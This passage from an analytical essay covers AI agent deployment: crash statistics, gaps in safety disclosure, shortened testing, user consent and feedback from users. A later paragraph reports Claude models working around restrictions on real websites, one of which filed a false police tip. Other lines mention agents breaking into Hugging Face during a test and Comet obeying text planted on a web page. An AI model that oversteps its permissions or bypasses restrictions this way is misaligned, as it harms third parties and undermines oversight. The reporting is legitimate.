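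These results do not show which company has the safer software, because Waymo's figures describe software driving alone and Tesla's describe software together with a person who can correct it. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 999 out of 1,000 mistakes. It will crash once every million miles. A second system that makes a mistake every 10,000 miles will crash just as often if drivers trust it more and catch only 99 out of 100. Without drivers, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second.

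The driving conditions also differ. People often use driver assistance on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and they can switch it off when driving becomes difficult. Most of the miles in Waymo's study were on city streets in a few places with little snow. The companies also compare their cars with human drivers in different ways. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and compares its fairly new cars with an average that includes many old ones.

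The two companies may not count crashes equally well. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is not public, so that it could calculate its own crash rates.

Outsiders also see only part of each crash report. NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system was built for), and the written account of what happened. Tesla has routinely asked for this. When the first two items are withheld, outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars safer, or whether the system failed in conditions it was built for or the driver used it outside them.

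*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on before the crash, but the public record did not establish whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports similar gaps in the record of another death. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added further cases with redacted records.

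Even a complete record that the system was "engaged" would not show that it caused the crash. NHTSA's reporting rule covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the driver may have taken over by the time of impact. In one fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

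At the American rate in 2013, ordinary driving would lead to about 65 deaths over six billion miles. Journalists have identified a handful of fatal crashes involving FSD, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell how many others there have been. The known crashes are therefore not evidence that FSD is either more dangerous or safer than ordinary driving.

### What the makers of AI agents publish

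The public has even less information about AI agents than about cars. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information, eight of them about safety, such as the results of the developer's tests and whether an outside group had also tested it. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56 percent), compared with about 8 percent of the other entries.

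Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often relied on tests of the underlying model. Those tests are useful but incomplete, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, a model that answers banking questions well may still press the wrong button on a bank's website.

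The gaps varied by kind of agent:

| Kind of agent | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Agents for business workflows | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Perplexity's Comet comes close to the hypothetical agent that can do anything in a browser. Staufer and colleagues found that it doesn't ask for approval while carrying out a task a user has given it. They found no published safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet. In 2025, security researchers showed that it could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. ChatGPT Agent can also use websites, but it asks for approval before steps such as making payments, and OpenAI published an evaluation of it.

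Agents for business workflows pose a different problem because testing is split among several companies. HubSpot's customers, for example, set up their own agents on its platform using a model from OpenAI. The customer knows the intended use but cannot inspect the model, while HubSpot cannot foresee every use. Each of the three companies may assume that another has done a step in the testing. Some information about testing may also be missing for a good reason, because a customer who defines a narrow task can test the agent on that task and has no duty to publish the results.

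The absence of published test results is only weak evidence that a company did no testing. A company may keep its results private to avoid helping attackers or competitors. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and some correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 percent replied at all and only four made substantive comments. Without published results, buyers cannot tell a careful company from a careless one.

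Developers publish capability results more often than safety results. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability test scores, but the developers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests. An earlier survey, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance among 67 agents at the end of 2024. About 70 percent had public documentation, but fewer than 10 percent had published results from external safety testing. The two surveys chose agents by different rules, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure improved.

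### Has speed shortened testing?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, after speaking to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models, down from months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and one person who took part said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some people also criticised the company for testing earlier versions of its models than the ones it released.

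OpenAI attributed the quicker testing to more efficient methods, including automated tests, and said that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also said that the versions it had tested were essentially the same as those it released. A few days later it published a revised safety framework, which described automated tests as a way to keep up with more frequent releases. The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a response to the pressure that Armstrong and colleagues describe in their model of a race. OpenAI said, however, that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would still keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

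Automation can fit more safety tests into a shorter period by running them in parallel, but it does not shorten a test that consists of one long task. Testing an agent on a task that takes it a week requires at least a week, and longer if the developer fixes a fault and tests again. The shortest sensible testing period therefore grows as agents take on longer tasks.

Automation also works best on failures that somebody has already thought of. The testers who found new capabilities in GPT-4 after two months were exploring, and automated tests could check for those capabilities only after a person had found them. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, said it had tested the model for a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort might reveal greater abilities.

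Developers sometimes accept delays despite commercial pressure. In 2026, OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a long-running model after finding failures that its tests had missed, and in September it halted the release of another model over safety concerns. The team that Cannavale and colleagues describe also delayed its agent after finding overconfidence. The OpenAI cases show that the company will accept some delay when it sees a specific danger, but they don't establish how long it tests a model when no alarming result appears. The first case also suggests that the original tests were too narrow.

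The best-supported conclusion is that OpenAI's testing period had become shorter by 2025, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the tests became worse. Developers could settle much of this by publishing when testers first received a model, which version they had, what they found, and whether any result changed the release date. For most agents in the 2025 Index, developers published no safety results, so outsiders could not count the days of testing.

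More testing is not always safer, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity abilities, so the test itself caused the harm. To find out whether an agent can attack computers, a developer has to let it try, which calls for an isolated environment with firm limits on which systems the agent can reach. Adding months to such a test gives the developer more time to find dangerous abilities, but it also gives the agent more time to use them if those limits fail.

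## Effects on user consent

A developer can test an agent thoroughly and still use it on people who never agreed to it. Consent matters for its own sake and for safety, because people who have chosen to try an agent know it is there and can watch what it does.

### What valid consent needs

Most accounts of consent in law and medical ethics share four conditions. People must have enough information to understand what they are agreeing to. They must be able to refuse without losing something unrelated. They must agree to something specific, such as one operation or one use of their data, and be able to withdraw later. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, includes all four. It defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and requires companies to make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. But the GDPR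 covers only personal data, and companies can often process that data without consent, for example when they need it to fulfil a contract.

Deploying AI features before users ask for them can undermine any of these conditions. An update that changes a program overnight may leave its users uninformed, and bundling an AI agent with Word leaves users no real choice if they have to give up Word to refuse the agent.

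Agents also make it hard for users to consent to specific actions. A surgical patient agrees to a particular operation, but someone who lets an agent "manage travel bookings" approves a whole category of actions, from which the agent later chooses. Suppose the agent finds a cheaper hotel and cancels the user's original, non-refundable booking. The user permitted cancellations but would have refused this one, and nobody could have listed it at set-up.

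If an agent asks before every action, its user will soon start clicking "yes" without reading. An agent that takes 20 steps per task and gets ten tasks a week would ask 200 questions a week. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had partly switched from approving steps to supervising. Supervising can work when a programmer is watching the screen and can undo a change, but it works badly for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

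One compromise is to narrow the permission. A user might let an agent pay up to €50 to shops they have used before, until Friday, and have it ask about anything else. The user then knows roughly what may happen without approving each payment. But the supplier has to build in those limits, and it will struggle to guess which ones users need if it doesn't yet know what they want an agent for.

Consent is also harder to manage when it involves a group or lasts a long time. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) examines AI assistants in messaging apps that encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. If one member of a group chat asks an assistant for a summary, and the assistant runs on a company's servers, everyone's messages may leave the encrypted conversation, although the other members haven't agreed to this and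 may never find out. The paper recommends processing messages on the user's own device where possible, and generally keeping assistants off until people opt in. It also advises companies to plan how to manage consent over time. This matters for agents because a supplier can replace the underlying model while the old permissions stay in force.

### Release as an experiment on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, examines what makes it acceptable to introduce a technology that nobody fully understands. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. OpenAI describes the same situation when it argues that developers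 can learn only so much in a laboratory.

Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions, which he groups under four principles from medical ethics:

- To avoid harm, the people running the experiment should have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They should monitor and contain those risks, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society in or making it less resilient, and be able and willing to stop.
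- To do good, they should have reason to expect a social benefit and make clear who is responsible for what.
- To respect autonomy, they should inform the people affected, let them influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and get approval from a democratically legitimate body.
- To be just, they should distribute hazards and benefits fairly, protect vulnerable people, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

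His framework relies on a combination of information, influence, collective approval and the chance to leave, rather than on informed consent from every individual, as a medical trial would. New technologies usually affect whole groups, and if everyone had to agree, one person could stop a railway.

Not every condition on the list suits every product. Few people would want a parliament to vote on a spreadsheet feature, for example. But the list does distinguish gradual release from early release. A developer that starts with a few thousand volunteers can contain the risks, scale up deliberately and let people withdraw. A developer that turns on an agent for everyone at once can no longer contain the risks or scale up deliberately, and users can withdraw only if they can find out how to turn the agent off.

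### How much defaults matter

A default can make it look as though people have consented when they have merely done nothing. Jon Jachimowicz and three colleagues combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). They found an average effect of $d = 0.68$, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83, where $d$ measures the difference between opt-out and opt-in groups in standard deviations. A standard formula converts this into a ratio of odds:

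$$\text{odds ratio} = e^{\pi d/\sqrt{3}} = e^{1.23} \approx 3.4$$

Suppose 20 percent of users would turn on a feature themselves (odds of 0.25). If the supplier turns it on by default, the odds rise to about 0.86, so 46 percent end up with it. More than half of those users would not have turned it on themselves.

The effect of defaults varied a great deal between studies. Several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had. A supplier that turns on a poorly tested agent by default may therefore be recommending it to customers without meaning to.

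The average may also be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias when they reanalysed a larger collection of studies on "nudges", which include defaults. They found no good evidence of an average effect across all nudges, and the result for the group that includes defaults was inconclusive.

For software settings, though, the average odds ratio of 3.4 could be too low. About 1 percent of Firefox users turned off all its AI features. If that ratio applied, almost 97 percent would have turned the features on if Mozilla had left them off, which is hard to believe. A likely explanation is that participants in many experiments were shown the choice, whereas Firefox users had to look for it.

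### Interfaces that favour AI

Suppliers can also steer people without changing a default. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) studied how software that had worked without generative AI was promoting its new AI features. Over four months from September 2024, they gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 programs and apps. They noted changes in software they used and asked colleagues, friends, family and Mastodon followers for more examples. They grouped the examples by strategy, then labelled each one and compared the results with an existing catalogue of deceptive patterns, which are designs that steer people towards choices that benefit the company.

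AI features often took up the most valuable space on the screen. In the note-taking program Notion, they filled nearly a third of a toolbar. Snapchat kept its AI assistant above users' conversations with friends, and users could not remove it. Some designs made it easy to start AI by accident. Notion, for example, opened its assistant when a user pressed the space bar, while other commands required a slash.

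Some apps made AI features hard to refuse. The exercise app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts without offering a way to turn them off, and other apps offered "maybe later" as the only way to decline. AI buttons were prominent, but the settings that stop a company from training AI on personal data were harder to reach. On the social network X, reaching that setting took five steps.

Critics also object to how companies describe AI. Sparkle icons and words such as "magic" suggest that a feature will be useful without explaining what it does, and names such as "Copilot" suggest a capable colleague. Users who don't know what a feature is supposed to do cannot judge its risks, so their consent may not be informed.

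Beignon and colleagues object to companies pushing people into using AI features, but acknowledge that these patterns are not deceptive in the usual sense, since "users know that they are using AI features". Their study establishes that these designs existed in well-known products, but not how common they were or how many people they influenced. They give no percentages because the collection reflects what the researchers and their contacts happened to use, which was mostly American software and some European. They did not ask users how they reacted or designers what they intended, and some of the interfaces had changed before they submitted the paper. Their main concern was the environmental cost of AI rather than safety.

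### Microsoft's record, from Recall to Teams

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the owner can search for anything they have seen on their computer. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new range of PCs that went on sale on 18 June. The pictures stayed on the PC, but security researchers found that a test version stored text from them in an unencrypted database, which malicious software could copy. On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on. On 13 June it withdrew the feature from the launch. It started testing a rebuilt version with volunteers in November 2024 and released it generally in April 2025.

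Some of van de Poel's conditions show how much the second version improved:

| Condition | Recall as first planned | Recall as relaunched |
|---|---|---|
| People can decline or withdraw | On unless the owner turned it off | Off unless the owner turns it on, and removable |
| The maker contains the risk | Unencrypted database | Encrypted data that opens after an identity check |
| The maker scales up deliberately | All the new PCs at once | Five months of tests with volunteers first |
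| The maker informs everyone affected | Other people in a chat may not know | Other people in a chat may not know |

Consent remained a problem because Microsoft's Recall can save messages from people who have never used it. In May 2025, the developers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, made its Windows version block screenshots by default. They complained that Microsoft had given them no simpler way to keep Signal chats out of Recall.

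In autumn 2025, Microsoft began automatically installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that already had its Office programs. Company administrators could block the app, and Microsoft did not install it automatically in the European Economic Area. The company paused the installations in 2026 and later resumed them.

PPC Land reports that LG also added a Copilot icon to its televisions and gave owners no way to delete it. A spokesman said that the icon was only a shortcut to a website, and that the microphone would work only with "the customer's explicit consent". LG had no definite date for letting owners remove the icon. The shortcut is a small imposition because it does nothing until someone selects it, and LG was right to treat the microphone as more serious. But owners had not agreed to either when they bought their televisions.

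Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote that the operating system was "evolving into an agentic OS". Developers reacted angrily, and he conceded that "we have work to do", mostly on everyday usability, according to The Stack. Microsoft later reduced the number of AI features in Windows, as TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* describes. Nadella told financial analysts that the company was working to "win back fans", according to IT Pro's *'We are focused on fundamentals, prioritizing quality'*.

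The Teams change followed in July 2026. Besides Copilot, Moore lists Facilitator, which takes notes during a meeting, and Recap, which summarises it afterwards, as tools that users would be able to turn off. An individual off switch gives people more control over their own screens, but both tools process what everyone says, so a person who turns them off may still appear in a colleague's summary. Knodel and colleagues found the same problem in group chats.

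Nadella denies that Microsoft forces Copilot on people. PlayGround.ru's *Глава Microsoft отрицает навязывание Copilot пользователям, но признаёт необходимость вернуть их доверие* reports that he said Copilot appears only when a user really needs it, but accepted that the company has to regain users' trust. The denial is hard to reconcile with the automatic installations, which didn't depend on whether anybody needed the app. He may have meant only that Copilot waits for a suitable moment to offer help, but even then Microsoft's software decides when the user needs it.

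Nadella told the journalist Alex Heath in an interview that the Windows team should focus first on basics such as update quality and driver stability, according to PlayGround.ru's *Глава Microsoft хочет сначала исправить обновления, драйверы и производительность Windows 11*. Sina's *纳德拉发话：Win11先修更新、驱动和性能，再谈AI* (2026) adds that Microsoft is in no hurry to add more AI features to Windows.

Microsoft's long-term plans still centre on agents. In October 2026 Nadella presented Windows as a place to run them, with many tasks staying on the user's own computer (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*). In November he described Copilot as the "new OS for work" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*). That month Windows Latest reported that Microsoft was removing Microsoft 365 apps with Copilot features that it had force-installed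 on Windows 11. Microsoft said it was removing them because they used a lot of memory and caused problems, not because owners hadn't asked for them.

Microsoft has repeatedly given users more control, but only after complaints. In Recall's case, the result was a safer product. *Microsoft is burning its Windows and Office safety blanket* (Okemwa, 2026) compares the company's AI strategy to a beta test, a trial of unfinished software for which testers usually volunteer.

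### Paying for Copilot in Australia

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleges that Microsoft did not show home subscribers the cheaper Classic plan until they began to cancel. If so, those who paid the higher price did not give informed consent to it, even if they liked Copilot.

Microsoft made its refund offer in November 2025, within weeks of the filing and before any court ruling. It also apologised and admitted that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI. That was a substantial concession, but subscribers stayed on the AI plan unless they opted out. To do so, they had to read the email, compare the plans and switch to the cheaper one. Research on defaults suggests that many who would have preferred the old plan will have stayed where they were. Microsoft could have moved everyone back and invited them to add Copilot, although some would then have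 lost a feature they had started to use.

### Cars that reported on their drivers

General Motors (GM) obtained permission for one purpose and used it for another. In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that GM had been selling details of its customers' driving to two data brokers, LexisNexis and Verisk, which supplied insurers. One Chevrolet Bolt driver's insurance price had risen by 21 percent. When he requested his LexisNexis file, he found a record of 640 trips over six months, with details of speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration.

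Much of the data came from Smart Driver, a feature of OnStar, GM's connected car service. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), GM presented Smart Driver as a way for people to assess their own driving, used a misleading process to enrol them, and did not clearly tell them that it would sell the data. GM recorded some cars' exact location as often as every three seconds. It ended its arrangements with the two brokers soon after the newspaper's report and then closed Smart Driver.

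The FTC announced a settlement in January 2025 and made its order final a year later. For five years, GM may not give drivers' location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the kind of company that supplies such files to insurers. For the order's full 20 years, GM must get people's express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending their location to emergency services. It must also let drivers get a copy of their data, ask for it to be deleted, and turn off precise location tracking if the car allows this.

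The order restores all four conditions of consent, but only for the future. It included no fine for GM and no refunds of higher insurance premiums. Insurers might argue that the data made prices fairer, since careful drivers could pay less. That would be a good reason to let drivers choose whether to share it, as some insurers do with tracking devices that customers request.

Remarks by Nadella in August 2026 help to explain why consumers often get less control than companies. According to Windows Latest, he said that businesses must control their own data, but that in the consumer market "there's got to be some value exchange", in which people may get something free in return for data. Such an exchange can be fair if people know about it. GM's customers, however, had paid for their cars and didn't know that they were also giving up data.

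### People who never chose

Users' consent, however well obtained, does not cover other people a product affects. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the safety driver, Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test. Pedestrians are offered no terms to accept or refuse, and can opt out only by staying off the street.

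Van de Poel's condition of democratic approval suits these cases better than individual consent. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The commission held a public hearing first, and the companies had to follow its rules. But city officials, including the fire chief, had objected that the cars were obstructing emergency crews. The commission had the legal authority to approve the experiment, although many of the people who would live with it opposed it.

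Employees can in theory refuse to use AI, but they can lose their jobs for it. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. In August 2025, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had not started using AI coding tools within about a week without a good reason. European data protection authorities consider that employees can rarely give free consent to their employers because of the imbalance of power between them.

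Employers have long chosen their workers' tools, and few people would expect an accountant to consent to each new version of Excel. A large employer may also be able to make an informed choice that a household cannot, because it has staff who test the software first. The arrangement becomes unfair when a company requires workers to use an AI agent and holds them responsible for the agent's mistakes without giving them time to check its work.

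Owners of the websites that agents visit have even less say. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose agent could shop on Amazon for users. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves and respect a website's decision to exclude them. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a user's instructions should have the same access as the user. But users can consent only for themselves, and an agent may place demands on a website that a person would not.

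AI models sometimes take actions that no user asked for. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes how its Claude models acted in ways its staff had not intended on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

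In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police systems marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, according to *Fortune*. The department had taken no part in the evaluation and could not have withdrawn from it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the incidents, since the website owners might otherwise never have known about them. A developer can protect third parties without asking each of them by testing agents on copies of websites and allowing access to live sites only where the owner agrees.

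### When people come to like what they resisted

Defenders of supplier-driven deployment can reply that first reactions are a poor guide to what people will value. On 5 September 2006 Facebook introduced News Feed, which gathered friends' activities into a single list on each user's home page, without warning users or giving them a way to turn it off. Facebook had fewer than ten million users, and within days more than 700,000 had joined a protest group. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out that News Feed showed people only what they could already see on their friends' pages. Three days after the launch he apologised and added privacy controls, but kept the feature.

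News Feed became the centre of Facebook, and other social networks copied it. David Kirkpatrick reports in *The Facebook Effect* (2010) that users viewed 12 billion pages in August 2006 and 22 billion in October. If Facebook had asked for permission first, many users would probably have refused something they soon used every day.

The increase in page views is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks. Page views would probably have risen without News Feed, because American students, then Facebook's main users, returned to college in September, and late that month Facebook opened to anyone over 13 with an email address. The version of News Feed that people accepted also had controls that the first one lacked, so the protest may have helped to make it acceptable. Anyone who still disliked it could avoid it only by giving up a network that their friends used.

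Facebook's next big experiment of this kind failed. In November 2007 it launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites unless they opted out. Users protested, as they had over News Feed. Facebook made Beacon opt-in within weeks and closed it in 2009 as part of a legal settlement. The company had believed that people would come to like both features, so its confidence did not predict which one they would accept. A supplier that cites News Feed as a precedent is choosing a case already known to have succeeded.

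Heavy use doesn't prove that people are glad to have a product. Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid a random group of American users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they report that these people became slightly happier on average and used Facebook less after the payments ended. The experiment tested Facebook as a whole, not News Feed alone, but a supplier could use the same method for an agent by turning it off for a random group of volunteers for a month and then asking whether they want it back.

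## Effects on the quality of feedback

Turning an agent off for a month may show whether people value it, but not what is wrong with it. A supplier has to hear about particular failures to learn that, and the defence of iterative deployment depends on the assumption that the supplier will hear about them.

### How a failure becomes a lesson

A failure improves a product only if it gets through five steps:

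1. The failure occurs.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user reports it.
4. The developer can interpret the report.
5. The developer acts on it.

Suppose an agent sorts one column of a spreadsheet but not the columns beside it, leaving many customers with the wrong address. The owner may not notice for weeks, and when she does, she may blame a colleague. If she blames the agent, she may restore the file from a backup and tell nobody. If she presses a thumbs-down button, the developer learns that she was unhappy but not why. If she writes that sorting broke the rows, an engineer can probably reproduce the fault, but a manager still has to decide that fixing it matters more than the next feature.

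The number of lessons is a product of all five steps:

$$L = E \times n \times r \times c \times a$$

where $E$ is the number of errors, $n$ the share that users notice, $r$ the share of those that they report, $c$ the share of reports clear enough to interpret, and $a$ the share of clear reports that the developer acts on. One weak step can waste good performance at all the others. Releasing a product more widely raises $E$, but it may lower $n$, $r$ and $c$.

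Software can report some failures, such as crashes, without the user's help. Crash reporting would not detect the sorted column, because the spreadsheet program did exactly what the agent told it to do.

### Lead users

In 1986 Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the idea of "lead users", who have a need months or years before most of the market does and expect to benefit a great deal from meeting it. Some of them build what they want before any company sells it. In the 1970s, for example, cyclists in California built the first mountain bikes from strong old frames and motorcycle parts. In 1988 von Hippel and Glen Urban studied people who designed printed circuit boards by computer and found that 87 percent of the lead users had built their own design system, compared with 1 percent of the others.

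Lead users are good at the middle three steps. They usually notice errors because they already do the task some other way and know what the result should look like. They want the product to work, so they have a reason to report errors. They can often say what went wrong, and sometimes how to fix it, so engineers can interpret their reports.

Lead users are less useful for finding problems that only other people have. They may work around a confusing screen without remembering it, or accept a risk that most people would refuse, as some of OpenClaw's early users did.

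### Why more users may send fewer reports

All the figures in this example are invented. One group of people sought out an agent, and another group got it by default. Each group experiences 1,000 errors:

| | Sought the agent | Got it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors noticed | 800 (80%) | 300 (30%) |
| Noticed errors reported | 200 (25%) | 15 (5%) |
| Share of all errors reported | 20% | 1.5% |

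Default release therefore produces more reports only if it causes more than about 13.3 times as many errors (20 ÷ 1.5). The other group would have to suffer about 13,300 errors to match the 200 reports from the people who sought the agent, and would never notice about 9,300 of those errors.

Turning an agent on by default can easily multiply its number of users by 100, so the developer may well receive more reports in total. But it receives only one report for every 67 errors among people who didn't seek out the agent, compared with one for every five among people who did.

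That drawback may be worth accepting to find rare failures. Suppose an agent deletes a folder once in ten million tasks. If 10,000 volunteers each give it ten tasks a week, it will delete a folder about once every two years, and the developer can expect to wait almost ten years for a report because most deletions go unreported. Ten million default users giving it tasks at the same rate would produce a report about every seven weeks, although around 67 people would lose a folder for each report.

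People who get a feature by default are also more varied than volunteers. A fault that affects only people who use a screen reader or write in Thai may never occur among the volunteers. A developer can partly solve this by recruiting such people for a trial.

A developer can also raise the rates at which users notice and report errors. If the agent listed every change it made, next to an "undo" button that let users explain what had gone wrong, default users might notice 60 percent of errors and report 10 percent of those. The developer would receive reports of 6 percent of errors, so default users would need to encounter only 3.3 times as many errors as the volunteers to produce the same number of reports.

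### Danish and American wind turbines

Denmark and the United States both began to support wind power seriously after the oil crisis of the 1970s, but their turbine makers learned from failures in very different ways. *Bricolage versus breakthrough* (Garud and Karnøe, 2003) describes the Danish approach as "bricolage", in which many people steadily improved a technology with what they had to hand, whereas the Americans tried for a breakthrough.

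Between 1974 and 1992, the US government spent about $486 million on wind power research and development, three quarters of it on contractors developing large turbines. Denmark spent $53 million, according to Herman's *Wind Energy Innovation Systems* (2012), which draws on Garud and Karnøe's figures. The United States also spent $900 million on market subsidies, compared with Denmark's $150 million. Yet Garud and Karnøe report that American research produced no viable turbine, large or small.

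*Creating Technological Momentum* (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010) explains that Danish wind turbine makers started from farm machinery and cared more about reliability than aerodynamic efficiency. They increased turbine size in small steps and released new models every two to three years. Most early owners were individuals or cooperatives who lived near their turbines and earned money only when the blades turned, so they noticed breakdowns quickly.

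The owners also had good ways to report what they noticed. They formed an association in 1978, and a magazine, *Naturlig Energi*, published how well each model performed, so a bad turbine hurt its maker's reputation. The government offered tax credits and subsidies in exchange for annual performance reports. By 1978 it was also funding a test station for small turbines, which published comparisons of models. Engineers could therefore check whether an owner's complaint reflected a fault in the design or just a bad site.

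American researchers approached wind turbines through aerospace engineering. The main federal programme, run by NASA and the Department of Energy, aimed to build turbines of three to five megawatts when commercial ones produced about 100 kilowatts. Its engineers chose the lightest materials they could and paid too little attention to how the blades would flex, and many blades cracked from fatigue. They also tried to develop all the parts of a new turbine at once, which made it harder to learn from one turbine before building the next.

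Private American makers sold many of their turbines to investors in California, where federal and state tax credits covered half the cost of a wind project in the early 1980s. Herman quotes a description of these investors as doctors and dentists who "never saw a wind turbine" and were satisfied once they had their tax credits. Garud and Karnøe argue that separating ownership from use weakened and delayed feedback to the makers. One American research director complained that his company heard about problems only through lawsuits.

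Even when wind turbine makers heard of a failure, they often didn't learn from it. Sovacool and Sawin report that American engineers mistook early failures for normal teething troubles. Some companies had two years of orders waiting, so they repaired broken turbines without improving the design. American turbines began to fail in large numbers in the mid-1980s. The federal tax credit ended in 1985, and most of the manufacturers left the market.

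By then, Danish companies had half the world market, and their turbines provided about 700 of California's 1,500 megawatts of wind power. In 1990 they supplied 45 percent of the world's turbine capacity. These sales are indirect but persuasive evidence of reliability, because Danish and American turbines competed in the same state under the same tax rules.

Denmark and the United States differed in their subsidies as well as in feedback. Danish subsidies fell gradually, from 30 percent of the investment in 1979 to 10 percent in 1988, whereas American support ended abruptly, which would have hurt even a good manufacturer. A comparison within Denmark helps separate the effect of the approach from that of the country. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, notes that Denmark's effort to develop large turbines in the 1980s did poorly compared with its work on small ones.

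Hendry and Harborne (2011), in *Changing the view of wind power development*, dispute the idea that practical experience explains Denmark's success. They argue that science-based research became important again as the industry developed and was "ultimately decisive for long-term success". In their account, practical learning came before formal research, the reverse of the usual model, in which research produces a technology and experience then makes it cheaper.

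Both accounts can be right about different periods. An owner can report that a gearbox keeps breaking, but can't explain how to design a blade many times longer than any yet built. Danish turbines eventually grew from kilowatts to megawatts, and by 2019 wind met 47 percent of the country's electricity demand, according to *Introducing the lens of markets-in-the-making to transition studies* (Karnøe, Kirkegaard and Caliskan, 2022). Research probably mattered more as the machines grew. The early American programme also had plenty of research, but its researchers heard too little from the people running turbines.

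The case therefore supports starting small, with owners who use the product and can compare results. It does not show that developers should wait for demand, since Denmark also subsidised turbines before they could compete. Feedback can also be lost when one person buys software and another uses it. An employer that pays for thousands of Copilot seats may know as little about the agent's mistakes as the dentists knew about gearboxes, unless it asks its staff.

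### Features that drivers switch off

People can also give feedback by switching a feature off. Researchers at IIHS, the American road safety institute, have measured this by recording which driver assistance systems were on in cars that owners brought to dealers for servicing. This is more reliable than asking drivers, who may not remember their settings or even know they have a system.

In an early study of Hondas, only about a third of the cars had their lane departure systems on, as IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* recounts. These systems warn drivers who drift out of their lane, or steer them back. All but one of the cars had forward collision warning on. The researchers then looked at 938 vehicles from nine carmakers, with results reported in The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017):

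| System | Share switched on |
|---|---|
| Blind spot monitoring | 99% |
| Rear cross-traffic alert | 97% |
| Front crash prevention | 93% |
| Driver monitoring alert | 90% |
| Lane departure warning | 51% |

Many drivers found the lane alerts annoying, though drivers did not reject assistance in general. Their annoyance mattered for safety because an earlier IIHS study had estimated that lane departure warning could be relevant to 23 percent of fatal crashes.

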